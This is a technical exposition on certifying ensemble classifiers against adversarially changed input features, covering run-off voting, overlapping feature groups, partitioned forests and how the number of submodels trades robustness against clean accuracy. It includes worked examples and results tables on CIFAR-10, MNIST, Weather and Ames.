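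Let T be odd, and suppose the output must not exceed an upper limit u. The median is the prediction in position (T + 1)/2 when the predictions are sorted from smallest to largest, so it is at or below u exactly when at least (T + 1)/2 of the predictions are. If each submodel votes "within the limit" or "over the limit" according to its own prediction, the median is within the limit exactly when "within" has the majority. This is true both before and after an attack, so the attacker can push the median over the limit only by overturning the vote. A corrupted submodel casts only one vote for "over", however large its output.

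If n predictions are within the limit, the lead is n − (T − n) = 2n − T. Halving this and rounding down gives

r = n − (T + 1)/2.

A lower limit works the same way with the directions reversed, and if there are two limits, the smaller result counts.

The earlier temperature example had predictions of 10, 11, 13, 14 and 19°C and a band from 9 to 15°C. The formula gives 4 − 3 = 1 for the upper limit and 5 − 3 = 2 for the lower limit, so r is the smaller of the two, 1.

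That band lies around the true temperature, 12°C, because Hammoudeh and Lowd score a test set this way. In practice nobody knows the true value, so the user must choose other limits, such as the temperature at which an alarm goes off. The radius depends heavily on this choice. With a tolerance of 7°C instead of 3°C, the same five predictions have r = 2, and with 1°C they have r = 0. Radii for numerical predictions are therefore comparable only when the tolerance is the same.

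## Replacing the single vote with a run-off election

Submodels that vote for a third label add nothing to the plurality certificate, and Hammoudeh and Lowd call them "wasted". In the earlier example, where labels 0, 1 and 2 received 8, 4 and 3 votes and the radius was 2, the three votes for label 2 were wasted.

But a submodel usually computes a score for every label and votes for the highest-scoring one. If all three of these submodels score label 0 above label 1, then eleven of the fifteen favour label 0 over its closest rival. An attacker should have to change more than three of them to reverse that majority, and a run-off election makes it possible to prove this.

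### How the two rounds work

Rezaei and colleagues proposed the run-off in 2023 for deep partition aggregation, a defence that divides training examples instead of features. The run-off raised that defence's certified robustness by several percentage points, and Hammoudeh and Lowd adopted it for FPA.

Round one is the same vote as before, except that it selects two labels, the leader a and the runner-up b. In round two, every submodel votes for whichever of a and b it scores higher. The label with more votes in this round becomes the prediction, with the same tie-break as before.

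In symbols, let s_t(x, y) be the score that submodel t gives label y, and let

h(y, y′) = the number of submodels t with s_t(x, y) > s_t(x, y′).

The head-to-head gap has the same form as the vote gap:

duel(y, y′) = h(y, y′) − h(y′, y) − 1[y′ < y].

The ensemble predicts a if duel(a, b) is zero or more, and b otherwise, so the runner-up of round one can win. For example, if labels 0, 1 and 2 receive 6, 5 and 4 votes, and the four submodels that voted for label 2 all score label 1 above label 0, label 1 wins round two by 9–6.

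Only the order of the scores within each submodel matters, so an attacker who controls one submodel controls only one vote in a head-to-head count. Adding up the scores across submodels would use more information, but the attacker could then make that submodel output a score large enough to outweigh all the others.

The run-off helps only if the submodels' scores are informative. If every submodel outputs only a label, its scores for all other labels are effectively equal, so a submodel that voted for a third label supports neither finalist. The run-off then gives the same prediction and radius as plurality.

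### Two ways to change the winner

Let w be the winner of round two. An attacker can make w lose round two or keep it from reaching that round. The certificate is the smaller of the numbers of changed features that w is guaranteed to survive in these two cases. As under plurality, one changed feature can narrow the vote gap between any two classes by at most two, even though it may now alter all of a submodel's scores.

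To beat w in round two, a rival y has to be a finalist and has to win the head-to-head count. The label l is already a finalist. Any other label must first pass l in round one. This gives

r₁ = the minimum, over all labels y other than w, of max{⌊gap(l, y)/2⌋, ⌊duel(w, y)/2⌋},

where gap(l, l) counts as 0. The formula takes a maximum because y must meet both conditions, so w is safe from y as long as either one fails. It does not add the two numbers, because one changed submodel can help with both. For example, a submodel that voted for l and scored w above y can be made to vote for y and score it above w. The minimum is there because the attacker will choose the easiest rival.

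To keep w out of round two, the attacker needs two other labels, y and y′, to pass it in round one, making gap(w, y) and gap(w, y′) both negative. Moving a vote from w to y lowers gap(w, y) by two and also lowers gap(w, y′) by one, because w has lost a vote. The attacker can divide the moves between y and y′ in any way, so the certificate has to allow for the division that helps the attacker most.

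Hammoudeh and Lowd do this with a dynamic programme, a method that solves small cases first and builds larger ones from them. Let dp[Δ, Δ′] be the number of changes that w is sure to survive when its gaps over the two rivals are Δ and Δ′. Then

dp[Δ, Δ′] = 1 + min{dp[Δ − 2, Δ′ − 1], dp[Δ − 1, Δ′ − 2]},

starting from dp[Δ, Δ′] = 0 whenever the larger gap is at most 1, with the exception of (1, 1). From gaps of 1 and 0, moving one vote to the label with the gap of 1 makes both gaps −1, and w is out. From gaps of 1 and 1, one move leaves −1 and 0, and a gap of 0 still places w ahead. The general formula therefore applies at (1, 1) and gives a value of 1.

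The bound for this kind of attack is

r₂ = the minimum of dp[gap(w, y), gap(w, y′)] over all pairs of labels other than w,

and the certified radius is r = min{r₁, r₂}.

The exception matters in Hammoudeh and Lowd's four-column example, where plurality voting gives a certified radius of r = 0 and the run-off gives r = 1. With four submodels and three labels, only a 2–1–1 vote can produce those radii, and in that vote the leading label is exactly one vote ahead of each of the others.

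### Checking the base case

Hammoudeh and Lowd's paper gives conflicting conditions for setting dp to zero, which could mislead anyone implementing the method. The main text sets it to zero when the *larger* gap is at most 1, but the corresponding lemma in the supplement has the *smaller* gap. The lemma's proof uses the larger gap, so "smaller" is almost certainly a mistake.

A small example confirms this. Suppose seven submodels vote 3–1–3 for labels 0, 1 and 2, and label 0 wins the run-off. Its gaps are 2 over label 1 and 0 over label 2. No single change can remove it from the run-off. The most dangerous change moves a vote from label 0 to label 1, giving 2–2–3, and label 0 keeps second place on the tie-break. Two such moves give 1–3–3 and remove it. The main text's rule correctly gives 1 as the number of changes label 0 can withstand without leaving the run-off, while the supplement's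 rule gives 0.

Code that follows the supplement would not certify anything falsely, since stopping early can only make the radius smaller. But it would lose much of the run-off's benefit. A label that came second in round one and then won the run-off would always get a radius of 0, because its gap to the leader is negative.

The recursion also has a closed form, which makes a convenient test for the code. As long as w is among the top two to begin with,

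dp[Δ, Δ′] = max{⌊Δ/2⌋, ⌊Δ′/2⌋, ⌊(Δ + Δ′ + 1)/3⌋}.

Each change lowers either gap by at most two and the sum of the gaps by at most three. Ejecting w requires both gaps to reach −1, so their sum must reach −2. Each of the three terms counts the changes an attacker can make without meeting the corresponding requirement. The value never falls when a gap grows, so it is enough to look up the two rivals closest to w instead of every pair.

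### The fifteen votes again

Suppose labels 0, 1 and 2 receive 8, 4 and 3 votes, the three submodels that vote for label 2 all score label 0 above label 1, and the four that vote for label 1 all score label 0 above label 2.

Round one selects labels 0 and 1. In round two, label 0 gets votes from the eight submodels that chose it in round one and the three that chose label 2, so it wins 11–4, giving w = 0 and l = 1. Label 0 would beat label 2 by 12–3, which would matter only if label 2 reached the final. Since label 0 wins every tie, the head-to-head gaps are 7 and 9.

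The attacker has two possible rivals for round two.

| Rival y | Changes l survives against y in round one | Changes w survives head to head | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (already a finalist) | ⌊7/2⌋ = 3 | 3 |
| 2 | ⌊(4 − 3)/2⌋ = 0 | ⌊9/2⌋ = 4 | 4 |

The easier rival is label 1, so r₁ = 3.

For the other kind of attack, label 0 has gaps of 8 − 4 = 4 and 8 − 3 = 5 in round one. Working upwards from the small cases:

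- dp[−1, 1] = 0 and dp[0, 0] = 0, from the base case;
- dp[−2, 2] = 1 + min{dp[−4, 1], dp[−3, 0]} = 1 + 0 = 1;
- dp[0, 3] = 1 + min{dp[−2, 2], dp[−1, 1]} = 1 + min{1, 0} = 1;
- dp[1, 2] = 1 + min{dp[−1, 1], dp[0, 0]} = 1 + 0 = 1, and dp[2, 1] is the same by symmetry;
- dp[2, 4] = 1 + min{dp[0, 3], dp[1, 2]} = 1 + 1 = 2;
- dp[3, 3] = 1 + min{dp[1, 2], dp[2, 1]} = 1 + 1 = 2;
- dp[4, 5] = 1 + min{dp[2, 4], dp[3, 3]} = 1 + 2 = 3.

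So r₂ = 3 as well. This matches the shortlist certificate worked out earlier for the same votes, because both require staying in the top two. The certified radius is min{3, 3} = 3, up from 2 under plurality. With the supplement's base case, dp[4, 5] would be 2 and there would be no improvement.

The attack that defeated plurality fails against the run-off. Moving three votes from label 0 to label 1 makes round one 5–7–3, so label 1 leads. In round two, the three submodels that voted for label 2 still support label 0, which wins 8–7. Changing a fourth vote makes round two 7–8, and the attack succeeds.

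### When the run-off certifies less

The gain depends on how the other submodels score the two finalists. An example can hold the votes at 8–4–3 and vary only how many of label 2's three voters score label 0 above label 1.

| Voters for label 2 that score label 0 above label 1 | Round two | Run-off radius | Plurality radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11–4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 10–5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 9–6 | 1 | 2 |
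| 0 | 8–7 | 0 | 2 |

The run-off is therefore not better for every input. It helps on average if submodels whose first choice is wrong still tend to rank the right label above its main competitor, which seems reasonable to expect of a submodel with some useful information.

The designer has to choose the voting rule first and certify the predictions of that rule, rather than compute both radii and report the larger one. In the bottom row, the plurality radius of 2 guarantees that label 0 keeps the most first-round votes, but a system that uses the run-off could change its prediction after one falsified feature.

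The run-off certificate can also be too cautious even when the attacker fully controls each submodel it touches. Suppose sixteen submodels vote 10–5–1 for labels 0, 1 and 2. The single voter for label 2 scores label 0 above label 1, and label 1's five voters all score label 2 above label 0. Label 0 then leads label 2 by 10–6 head to head, and label 1 leads label 2 by four votes in round one. Each lead, taken alone, survives changes to two submodels, so r₁ = 2.

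However, three changes are not enough. For label 2 to beat label 0 head to head, three of label 0's own voters must change, because all the other submodels already prefer label 2 to label 0. Moving those three votes to label 2 makes round one 7–5–4, so label 2 still misses the final. The formula assumes that each change can make the most possible progress towards both getting label 2 into the final and beating label 0 there, but no submodel in this example allows that. The true radius is 3, since beating label 0 with label 1 takes four changes.

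### Measured gains

Hammoudeh and Lowd found that the run-off improved certified accuracy for almost every number of submodels and every radius they compared. The largest gains they reported were 12.3 percentage points on MNIST and 3.8 on CIFAR-10. The table gives certified accuracies under strided division.

| Dataset | T | Radius r | Plurality (%) | Run-off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 115 | 13 | 47.7 | 50.0 |
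| CIFAR-10 | 115 | 26 | 33.5 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 115 | 52 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| MNIST | 25 | 8 | 66.4 | 71.5 |
| MNIST | 25 | 12 | 20.1 | 20.3 |
| MNIST | 60 | 4 | 70.3 | 76.6 |
| MNIST | 60 | 12 | 39.1 | 50.5 |
| MNIST | 60 | 28 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The gain from the run-off is largest at medium radii and nearly disappears at the largest ones. With 25 submodels, r = 12 requires a practically unanimous vote under either rule, and when the vote is unanimous, there are no submodels that chose a third label and whose votes the run-off could add. The radius still cannot exceed T/2, because the head-to-head lead cannot exceed T.

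The detailed results contain some differences larger than the headline ones, mainly for ensembles not worth using. On CIFAR-10 with 160 submodels, where a bad stride gives each submodel a single column, certified accuracy at r = 26 rose by 4.9 points. On MNIST with 240 submodels, clean accuracy rose by 20.2 points, but only to 48.3%.

The run-off raised the best median certified radius from 11 pixels to 13 on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST. The median was the same under both rules for small ensembles, with up to 25 submodels on CIFAR-10 and up to 20 on MNIST. Presumably the submodels in small ensembles mostly agree because each sees more pixels, so there are few third-label votes to recover.

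Comparing the two methods at the same median radius better shows how much clean accuracy the guarantee sacrifices. To reach a median of 11 on CIFAR-10, plurality needs 115 submodels and has a clean accuracy of 62.4%, while the run-off needs 55 submodels and has a clean accuracy of 70.3%. That gain of about eight points matters more to someone building a classifier than two extra pixels of radius. On MNIST, the run-off reaches a median of 10 at 96.1% clean accuracy, a higher median than plurality achieves with any number of submodels. Reaching the run-off's best median of 12 takes 60 submodels and lowers clean accuracy by almost nine points.

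With the number of submodels held fixed, the run-off changes clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one point for every ensemble of up to 500 submodels, with a tiny loss at a few sizes. On MNIST, the gain grows with the number of submodels, from 0.3 points with 25 to 3.7 with 60 and 14.8 with 150. When the submodels have very few pixels each, the right label often finishes second in the first vote and then wins the run-off.

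### What changing the rule requires

Switching to the run-off needs no retraining, since the submodels and their feature groups do not change. The program has to store each submodel's scores for all the labels, not just the winning label, along with the dp table. This table has on the order of T² entries, and the same table is used for every prediction. A designer with an existing ensemble can test both rules on validation data in an afternoon.

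A run-off doesn't increase the certified radii when there are only two labels. Every submodel votes for one of the two finalists in round one, so round two repeats the same count, and no third label can push the winner out of the top two. The pump classifier, with its labels "sound" and "failing", would get the same radii as before. The two-label votes that certify predictions on Weather and Ames wouldn't gain anything either, so Hammoudeh and Lowd report only plurality results for those datasets.

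No voting rule from 2025 or 2026 seems to improve on the run-off for this kind of certificate, and some recent defences do not use it. *AGNNCert* (2025), which protects graph classifiers, builds on an earlier defence that splits each graph into subgraphs and returns the class with the most votes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* also keeps the majority vote and improves only the certificate.

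Voting theory may offer another approach through the margin of victory, which is the fewest ballots that must change to alter an election's result. If each submodel's ranking of the labels is a ballot, the largest radius anyone could prove without looking inside the submodels is that margin minus one. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (2026) credits Xia with studying in 2012 how to compute the margin exactly for run-off elections. An exact margin would recover the lost feature in the 10–5–1 example, though nobody appears to have measured how often such cases arise in a real ensemble.

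## Letting the groups overlap

Letting the groups overlap changes the ensemble itself, whereas a run-off makes better use of its existing votes. If each feature goes to several submodels, the designer can add many more submodels without making their groups smaller, and the result depends less on how the features happen to be divided. But altering one feature can then change several votes.

### Why the certificate becomes a covering problem

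With disjoint groups, r altered features reach at most r submodels, so counting votes is enough to certify a prediction. If the groups overlap, the damage depends on which features the attacker picks, because two features may reach many of the same submodels. The attacker wants a few features that together reach as many as possible of the submodels that voted for the winning label. This is a covering problem. Hammoudeh and Lowd show in their work on regression that finding the exact radius is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

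A greedy shortcut, which repeatedly picks the feature that reaches the most remaining submodels, can produce a false certificate. Suppose the attacker must reach six submodels. Feature A reaches submodels 1 to 3, feature B reaches 4 to 6, and feature C reaches 2 to 5. The greedy method picks C first and then both A and B, which suggests that the prediction survives two changes. But A and B alone reach all six submodels, so it survives only one.

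Dividing the greedy answer by a known worst-case error factor makes it safe, but Hammoudeh and Lowd found that this correction usually cancels any gain from the overlap. Practical methods therefore restrict how the groups overlap, accept a radius that may be too small, or both.

### The partitioned forest

Calzavara and colleagues restrict the overlap by dividing the features into 2b + 1 disjoint groups, repeating this n times with different divisions, and pooling the trees. Their partitioned forest has one tree per group, or n(2b + 1) trees in total.

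An attack on b features still leaves most of the trees untouched. It reaches at most b trees in each division, so at most nb in all, and at least n(b + 1) remain.

But the untouched trees also have to be right. With b = 2 and n = 60, the forest has 300 trees, and two altered features can affect up to 120 of them. If 30 of the other 180 were already wrong, only 150 correct votes are certain, which is not a majority. This argument alone guarantees a correct prediction only if fewer than 30 of the 300 trees are wrong before the attack. In general, fewer than n/2 trees can be wrong, which is a share below 1/(4b + 2). That limit is 10% for b = 2 and less than 5% for b = 5, which is hard to meet when each tree uses only a fraction of the features.

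Calzavara and colleagues get a better guarantee by examining each row separately. For every feature, they list the correct trees that test it on the way to their prediction, with separate lists for raising and lowering its value. They then look for the b lists, at most one per feature, that together contain the most trees, which is a maximum-coverage problem. They certify the row if these trees are too few to overturn the majority.

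They check this with either a fast method or a thorough one. Suppose 60 of the 300 trees are wrong on a row, so the attacker needs another 90, and the two longest lists contain 50 and 45 trees. The fast method adds the two lengths, gets 95 and cannot certify the row. The thorough method tries every pair of lists and counts shared trees once. If these two lists share ten trees, they contain only 85 different trees, and if no other pair contains more, the row is certified.

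### What the forest achieved

The journal version, Calzavara (2021), reports the fullest experiments. It uses three public two-label datasets: Wine, with 178 rows and 13 features; Breast Cancer, with 569 rows and 30 features; and Spambase, with 4,600 emails and 57 features. Each forest had at most 300 trees. The attack tried every change that could affect the trees' predictions, so the accuracies below are exact.

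| Dataset | Features changed | Partitioned forest (%) | Random subspaces (%) | Random forest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 1 | 86.1 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Wine | 2 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 38.9 |
| Wine | 3 | 61.1 | 44.4 | 0.0 |
| Breast Cancer | 1 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 87.7 |
| Breast Cancer | 2 | 85.1 | 83.3 | 84.2 |
| Breast Cancer | 3 | 81.6 | 65.8 | 61.4 |
| Spambase | 1 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 76.6 |
| Spambase | 2 | 78.2 | 73.6 | 44.9 |

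"Random subspaces" is Ho's method, with each tree here using 20% of the features. In a random forest, every tree can use all the features. The partitioned forest is hardly better than random subspaces against one change but clearly better against three.

The Wine results deserve little weight. The test set has about 36 rows, so the forest's lead over random subspaces at one and two changes is only one wine. Always predicting the more common label would be right about 73% of the time whatever the attacker did, which beats the forest at three changes.

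The protection reduced clean accuracy somewhat. On Spambase, the forest tuned against two changes classified 86.6% of unattacked emails correctly, compared with 90.9% for random subspaces. On Breast Cancer, the figures for forests tuned against two or three changes were 93.0% and 95.6%, a difference of about three patients.

Another of Calzavara's tests isolates the effect of overlap by varying the number of divisions, since a forest built from a single division has disjoint groups. On Breast Cancer with b = 2, going from one division to 15 raised accuracy from 75.4% to 84.2% when two features were changed, while clean accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. Going to 30 divisions brought no further improvement.

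Preparing for a stronger attacker than expected also helped. With about 300 trees, raising b from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under three changes from 18.4% to 81.6%, while accuracy under one change fell only slightly, from 91.2% to 89.5%.

The certificates were close to the exact figures as long as the attacker made at most b changes. For b = 4 and three changes, both methods certified 79.8%, which was the exact accuracy. For b = 2 and three changes, they certified nothing, although the exact accuracy was 64.9%. A designer may therefore need a different forest for each target radius, which Hammoudeh and Lowd consider a drawback of the method.

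The fast method settled 80% of the Breast Cancer rows against three changes in about three milliseconds per row. Running it first and using the exhaustive attack only on the rows that neither method could certify cut the average time per row from about an hour to 36 seconds. The fast method also scales to images. On pairs of MNIST digits, such as 0 and 1, it certified what Calzavara calls a reasonable accuracy against more than 20 changed pixels.

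### The scheme borrowed from finite aggregation

For FPA, Hammoudeh and Lowd took their overlapping groups from a defence against altered training data. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, had extended deep partition aggregation so that each training example reaches several submodels. The version for features works like this:

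1. Divide the features into φT small groups, where φ is a whole number called the spread degree.
2. Send each small group to φ of φT submodels. The rule draws φ random offsets once and sends small group l to the submodels numbered l plus each offset, starting again from the beginning after the last submodel.
3. Train each submodel on the φ small groups it receives, and take a plurality vote.

Each submodel still receives 1/T of the features, and each feature still goes to 1/T of the submodels. Setting φ = 1 gives the ordinary disjoint scheme. On CIFAR-10, setting T = 25 and φ = 40 gives 1,000 groups of one or two pixels and 1,000 submodels, each of which receives about 41 pixels.

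The overlap does not restore the interactions that a division breaks up. Two small groups meet in about 1.6 of the 1,000 submodels on average, or 0.16% of the votes. With 25 disjoint groups, 3.9% of pixel pairs meet, each in one submodel of 25, so the average is also 0.16%. The overlap lets most pairs meet, but each in a smaller share of the votes than the few pairs that meet under a disjoint split.

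### Computing the bound

Let a be the winning label and y a rival. Of the φ submodels that see small group l, let A_l vote for a and Y_l vote for y. In the worst case, changing a feature in group l makes all φ of them vote for y. Each vote taken from a costs two, as before, and each vote taken from a third label costs one, so the total damage to the gap between a and y is

D_l = 2A_l + (φ − A_l − Y_l) = φ + A_l − Y_l.

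The radius against y is the largest number of D_l values, taken from largest to smallest, whose sum is at most gap(a, y). The certified radius is the smallest of these radii over all rivals. Checking only the runner-up is no longer enough, because a label with fewer votes may have them distributed among the submodels in a way that helps the attacker more.

In an example with six submodels and φ = 2, T is 3. Small group 1 goes to submodels 1 and 2, group 2 to submodels 2 and 3, and so on, with group 6 going to submodels 6 and 1. Submodel 6 votes for label 1 and the other five vote for label 0, so the gap is 4. Ties go to label 0. Groups 1 to 4 each reach two winning voters, so D = 2 + 2 − 0 = 4. Groups 5 and 6 each reach one voter for each label, so D = 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. One change reduces the gap by at most 4, so label 0 still wins, at worst on a 3–3 tie. Two changes could reduce it by 8, which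 is more than the gap, so r = 1.

Overlap gains nothing in that example, since counting a flat 2φ = 4 for each change would also give r = 1. It helps when each small group feeds both submodels that vote for the winner and submodels that don't. Suppose eight submodels form the same kind of ring. The odd-numbered ones vote for label 0, and the other four each vote for a different label. Label 0 has four votes to each rival's one and wins ties, so the gap is 3. Every small group feeds one submodel that votes for label 0 and one that doesn't, so D is at most 3 and r = 1. The flat count of 4 would give r = 0. Four disjoint submodels with half their votes for label 0 would also give r = 0, whether the votes split 2–1–1 or 2–2.

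A rough formula estimates the gain from overlap. Let s be the winner's lead as a share of all votes. If every small group reached the same mixture of voters, one change would reduce the lead by φ(1 + s) votes, and the radius would be about sT/(1 + s), compared with sT/2 for disjoint groups. With T = 25 and a lead of 40%, the radius would be 7 instead of 5. Real groups are less evenly mixed. When Wang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10's training images with T = 50 and φ = 32, this way of counting gave 38% of the test images a larger radius than assuming the same loss for every change did with the same submodels, by 1.18 training images on average.

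### The exact alternative

Adding up the damage can count a submodel twice if the attacker changes two of its small groups. The resulting bound is always safe but may be too low. An integer programme (an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers) can avoid this double counting. It marks each small group as attacked or not, counts each submodel with at least one attacked group as lost once, and finds the fewest attacked groups whose total damage exceeds the gap. The radius is that number minus one.

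Hammoudeh and Lowd used such a programme in their work on regression, where a solver often came close to the exact answer in a few seconds. If time runs out, the solver can still return a guaranteed bound. However, this is much slower than counting votes. For feature splitting, they tested only the simpler bound.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's printed programme for the case where one alteration is enough to corrupt a submodel can overstate the radius when groups overlap. If n of T predictions lie within the limit, n − (T + 1)/2 + 1 of them must change to push the median out. The programme finds the fewest alterations that reach one prediction fewer than that and reports that number of alterations as the radius, which is correct for disjoint groups. But suppose the groups overlap, four of five predictions are within the limit, and one alteration reaches two of those four. That alteration can leave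 only two predictions within the limit and so move the median out, yet the programme reports a radius of 1. Anyone adapting the programme can fix this by requiring the extra prediction and subtracting one from the result, as their version for sturdier submodels already does.

### Gains over random division, but seldom over striding

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared overlapping groups with disjoint random groups and with strided division. They set φ about as high as the feature count allowed and used plurality voting throughout. The table gives certified accuracies.

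| Dataset | T | φ | Radius r | Random, disjoint (%) | Overlapping (%) | Strided, disjoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 40 | 1 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 40 | 4 | 60.8 | 64.3 | 67.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 40 | 8 | 42.5 | 45.8 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 40 | 12 | 14.2 | 12.7 | 25.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 115 | 8 | 1 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 115 | 8 | 30 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 29.1 |
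| MNIST | 25 | 30 | 4 | 84.0 | 87.6 | 86.5 |
| MNIST | 25 | 30 | 8 | 57.5 | 61.8 | 66.4 |
| MNIST | 80 | 9 | 1 | 72.2 | 74.5 | 68.0 |

On CIFAR-10, striding beats overlap nearly everywhere and needs far fewer submodels. Each submodel takes about 540 seconds to train on one desktop computer, so training 25 takes under four hours and training 1,000 takes more than six days. Overlap does better on MNIST at small radii, where striding is weak. But at r = 8 with T = 25, striding with a run-off certifies 71.5%, almost ten points more than overlap, with no extra training.

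Overlap also does little for clean accuracy, since each submodel receives no more of the input than before. Wang and colleagues found the same when splitting training examples. On CIFAR-10 with T = 50, clean accuracy was 70.2% with disjoint parts and 70.4% with overlapping ones (φ = 32).

The gains shrink as T grows because every small group needs at least one feature, so φT cannot exceed the number of features. CIFAR-10 has 1,024 pixels, which allows φ = 40 with 25 groups but only φ = 8 with 115. By contrast, with 50,000 training examples and T = 50, φ could in principle reach 1,000. Hammoudeh and Lowd think this difference partly explains why overlap helps more against altered training data, where it raised certified accuracy by up to 3.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on a set of traffic signs.

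Hammoudeh and Lowd attribute the bound's looseness at large radii to double counting. With T = 25 and φ = 40, the bound counts 160 submodels for four changes, while four small groups picked at random would reach about 151. For twelve changes it counts 480, while twelve random groups would reach only about 387. An attacker can choose better than at random, but the bound clearly gets looser as r grows. The advantage of mixed voters also disappears, because a large radius requires a nearly unanimous vote, in which many small groups reach only submodels that voted for the winner. Each change to such a group is counted as reducing the vote margin by the full 2φ, as in the flat count.

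On tabular data, where striding has no consistent advantage, overlap makes certified accuracy vary less between trials. On Weather with T = 11, going from disjoint groups to φ = 11 raised mean certified accuracy at r = 4 from 42.5% to 44.2% over ten trials and cut the standard deviation from 4.4 points to 1.9. At r = 5, the standard deviation fell from 4.4 points to 1.3, but the mean also fell, from 19.4% to 17.5%.

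A designer who can compare divisions on validation data may do better with disjoint groups, because a large spread also means that some divisions are unusually good. If the results at r = 4 are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten random divisions should certify about 49%. Trying ten divisions requires training 110 submodels, slightly fewer than the 121 in the overlapping ensemble, and only the 11 from the chosen division have to run after deployment.

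## Choosing the number of submodels: what robustness costs in accuracy

The number of submodels, T, largely determines both how many changed features an ensemble can withstand and how accurate it is without an attack. Raising T adds votes, and since the number of certified changes, r, cannot exceed T/2, a larger ensemble can in principle certify more changes. But it also leaves fewer features for each submodel, so each vote is more likely to be wrong.

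### How the radius rises and then falls

Let p be the share of the votes that go to the true label and q the share that goes to its strongest rival. The true label then leads by T(p − q) votes. Ignoring ties and rounding, the plurality certificate is half of that lead:

r ≈ T(p − q)/2.

If p and q stayed the same, doubling T would double the radius. In practice, p − q shrinks as each submodel gets fewer features. The table uses invented vote counts for one input and assumes that the true label wins ties.

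| T | Votes for the true label | Votes for the strongest rival | p − q | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 80% | 4 |
| 25 | 20 | 3 | 68% | 8 |
| 50 | 31 | 7 | 48% | 12 |
| 100 | 44 | 16 | 28% | 14 |
| 200 | 60 | 40 | 10% | 10 |
| 400 | 88 | 84 | 1% | 2 |

Doubling the number of submodels, T, raises the radius only if p − q falls by less than half. Going from 50 to 100 submodels raises the radius, because p − q falls only from 48% to 28%. Going from 100 to 200 does not. In general, the radius peaks where adding 1% more submodels reduces p − q by 1% of its value.

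The CIFAR-10 results of Hammoudeh and Lowd follow the same pattern. The median plurality radius was 8 with 25 submodels, 10 with 55, 11 with 115 and 4 with 250. A radius of r requires a lead of at least 2r votes, so the lead on the test image with the median radius was at least 64%, 36%, 19% and 3% of the votes, respectively.

### The measured trade-off

The next table shows the trade-off on all four datasets, with run-off voting for the image datasets and the median prediction for Weather and Ames. A single model (T = 1) has a certified radius of 0.

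| Dataset | T | Features per submodel (rounded) | Clean accuracy (%) | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 1,024 | 95.4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 205 | 91.8 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 41 | 78.6 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 55 | 19 | 70.3 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 115 | 9 | 62.4 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 4 | 53.5 | 5 |
| MNIST | 1 | 784 | 99.6 | 0 |
| MNIST | 5 | 157 | 99.5 | 2 |
| MNIST | 25 | 31 | 96.1 | 10 |
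| MNIST | 60 | 13 | 87.2 | 12 |
| MNIST | 150 | 5 | 67.3 | 5 |
| Weather | 1 | 128 | 92.6 | 0 |
| Weather | 5 | 26 | 85.3 | 2 |
| Weather | 11 | 12 | 82.5 | 3 |
| Weather | 21 | 6 | 76.1 | 4 |
| Weather | 51 | 3 | 55.3 | 1 |
| Ames | 1 | 352 | 88.1 | 0 |
| Ames | 5 | 70 | 84.6 | 1 |
| Ames | 11 | 32 | 78.5 | 2 |
| Ames | 21 | 17 | 65.5 | 3 |
| Ames | 41 | 9 | 52.9 | 1 |

The guarantee reduces clean accuracy least on MNIST, where a median radius of 10 pixels loses 3.5 points. On Ames, a median radius of three columns loses 22.5 points, about 3 for the first column, 6 for the second and 13 for the third.

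When the single model is very accurate, a loss of a few percentage points can mean many times more mistakes. On MNIST, going from one model to 25 submodels raises the error rate from 0.43% to 3.94%, about nine times as many mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the same change produces almost five times as many. The loss is larger still for anyone who would otherwise use a more accurate single model than Hammoudeh and Lowd's small, fast network.

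However, they used the same training settings for every T, and they note that tuning them for each ensemble size could improve the results. The accuracy losses in the table may therefore be larger than the guarantee requires.

Past its peak, the median radius is a poor measure of robustness because it drops to minus infinity once clean accuracy falls below 50%, however robust the remaining correct predictions are. With 500 submodels on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is 44.6%, but the ensemble certifies 27.6% of the test images against 52 changed pixels, compared with 8.2% for the ensemble with the best median radius. Even with 1,024 submodels that each receive a single pixel, the ensemble classifies 35.5% of the images correctly, while random guessing would get 10% right.

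### Choosing T for a stated budget

Anyone who can estimate the number of features an attacker might change, r, should choose T by certified accuracy at that r rather than by the median. The table illustrates this choice with certified accuracies (in per cent) on Weather, where r = 0 gives clean accuracy.

| T | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 | r = 6 | r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
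| 5 | 85.3 | 77.4 | 62.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 82.5 | 76.3 | 67.6 | 55.5 | 39.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 81.1 | 75.2 | 68.2 | 59.0 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 0 |
| 21 | 76.1 | 70.8 | 64.7 | 57.7 | 50.0 | 33.0 | 14.3 |
| 31 | 67.1 | 62.8 | 58.2 | 53.4 | 48.8 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| 45 | 58.0 | 55.0 | 51.9 | 48.8 | 45.6 | 38.8 | 31.3 |

The best number of submodels, T, is 5 for an attack budget r of one column, 15 for two or three, 21 for four and 45 for six or eight. Small ensembles are more accurate at low budgets, but their accuracy falls quickly as r nears their limit of T/2, while that of large ensembles declines slowly. The accuracy curves for any two ensemble sizes therefore cross at some budget, above which the larger ensemble is more accurate.

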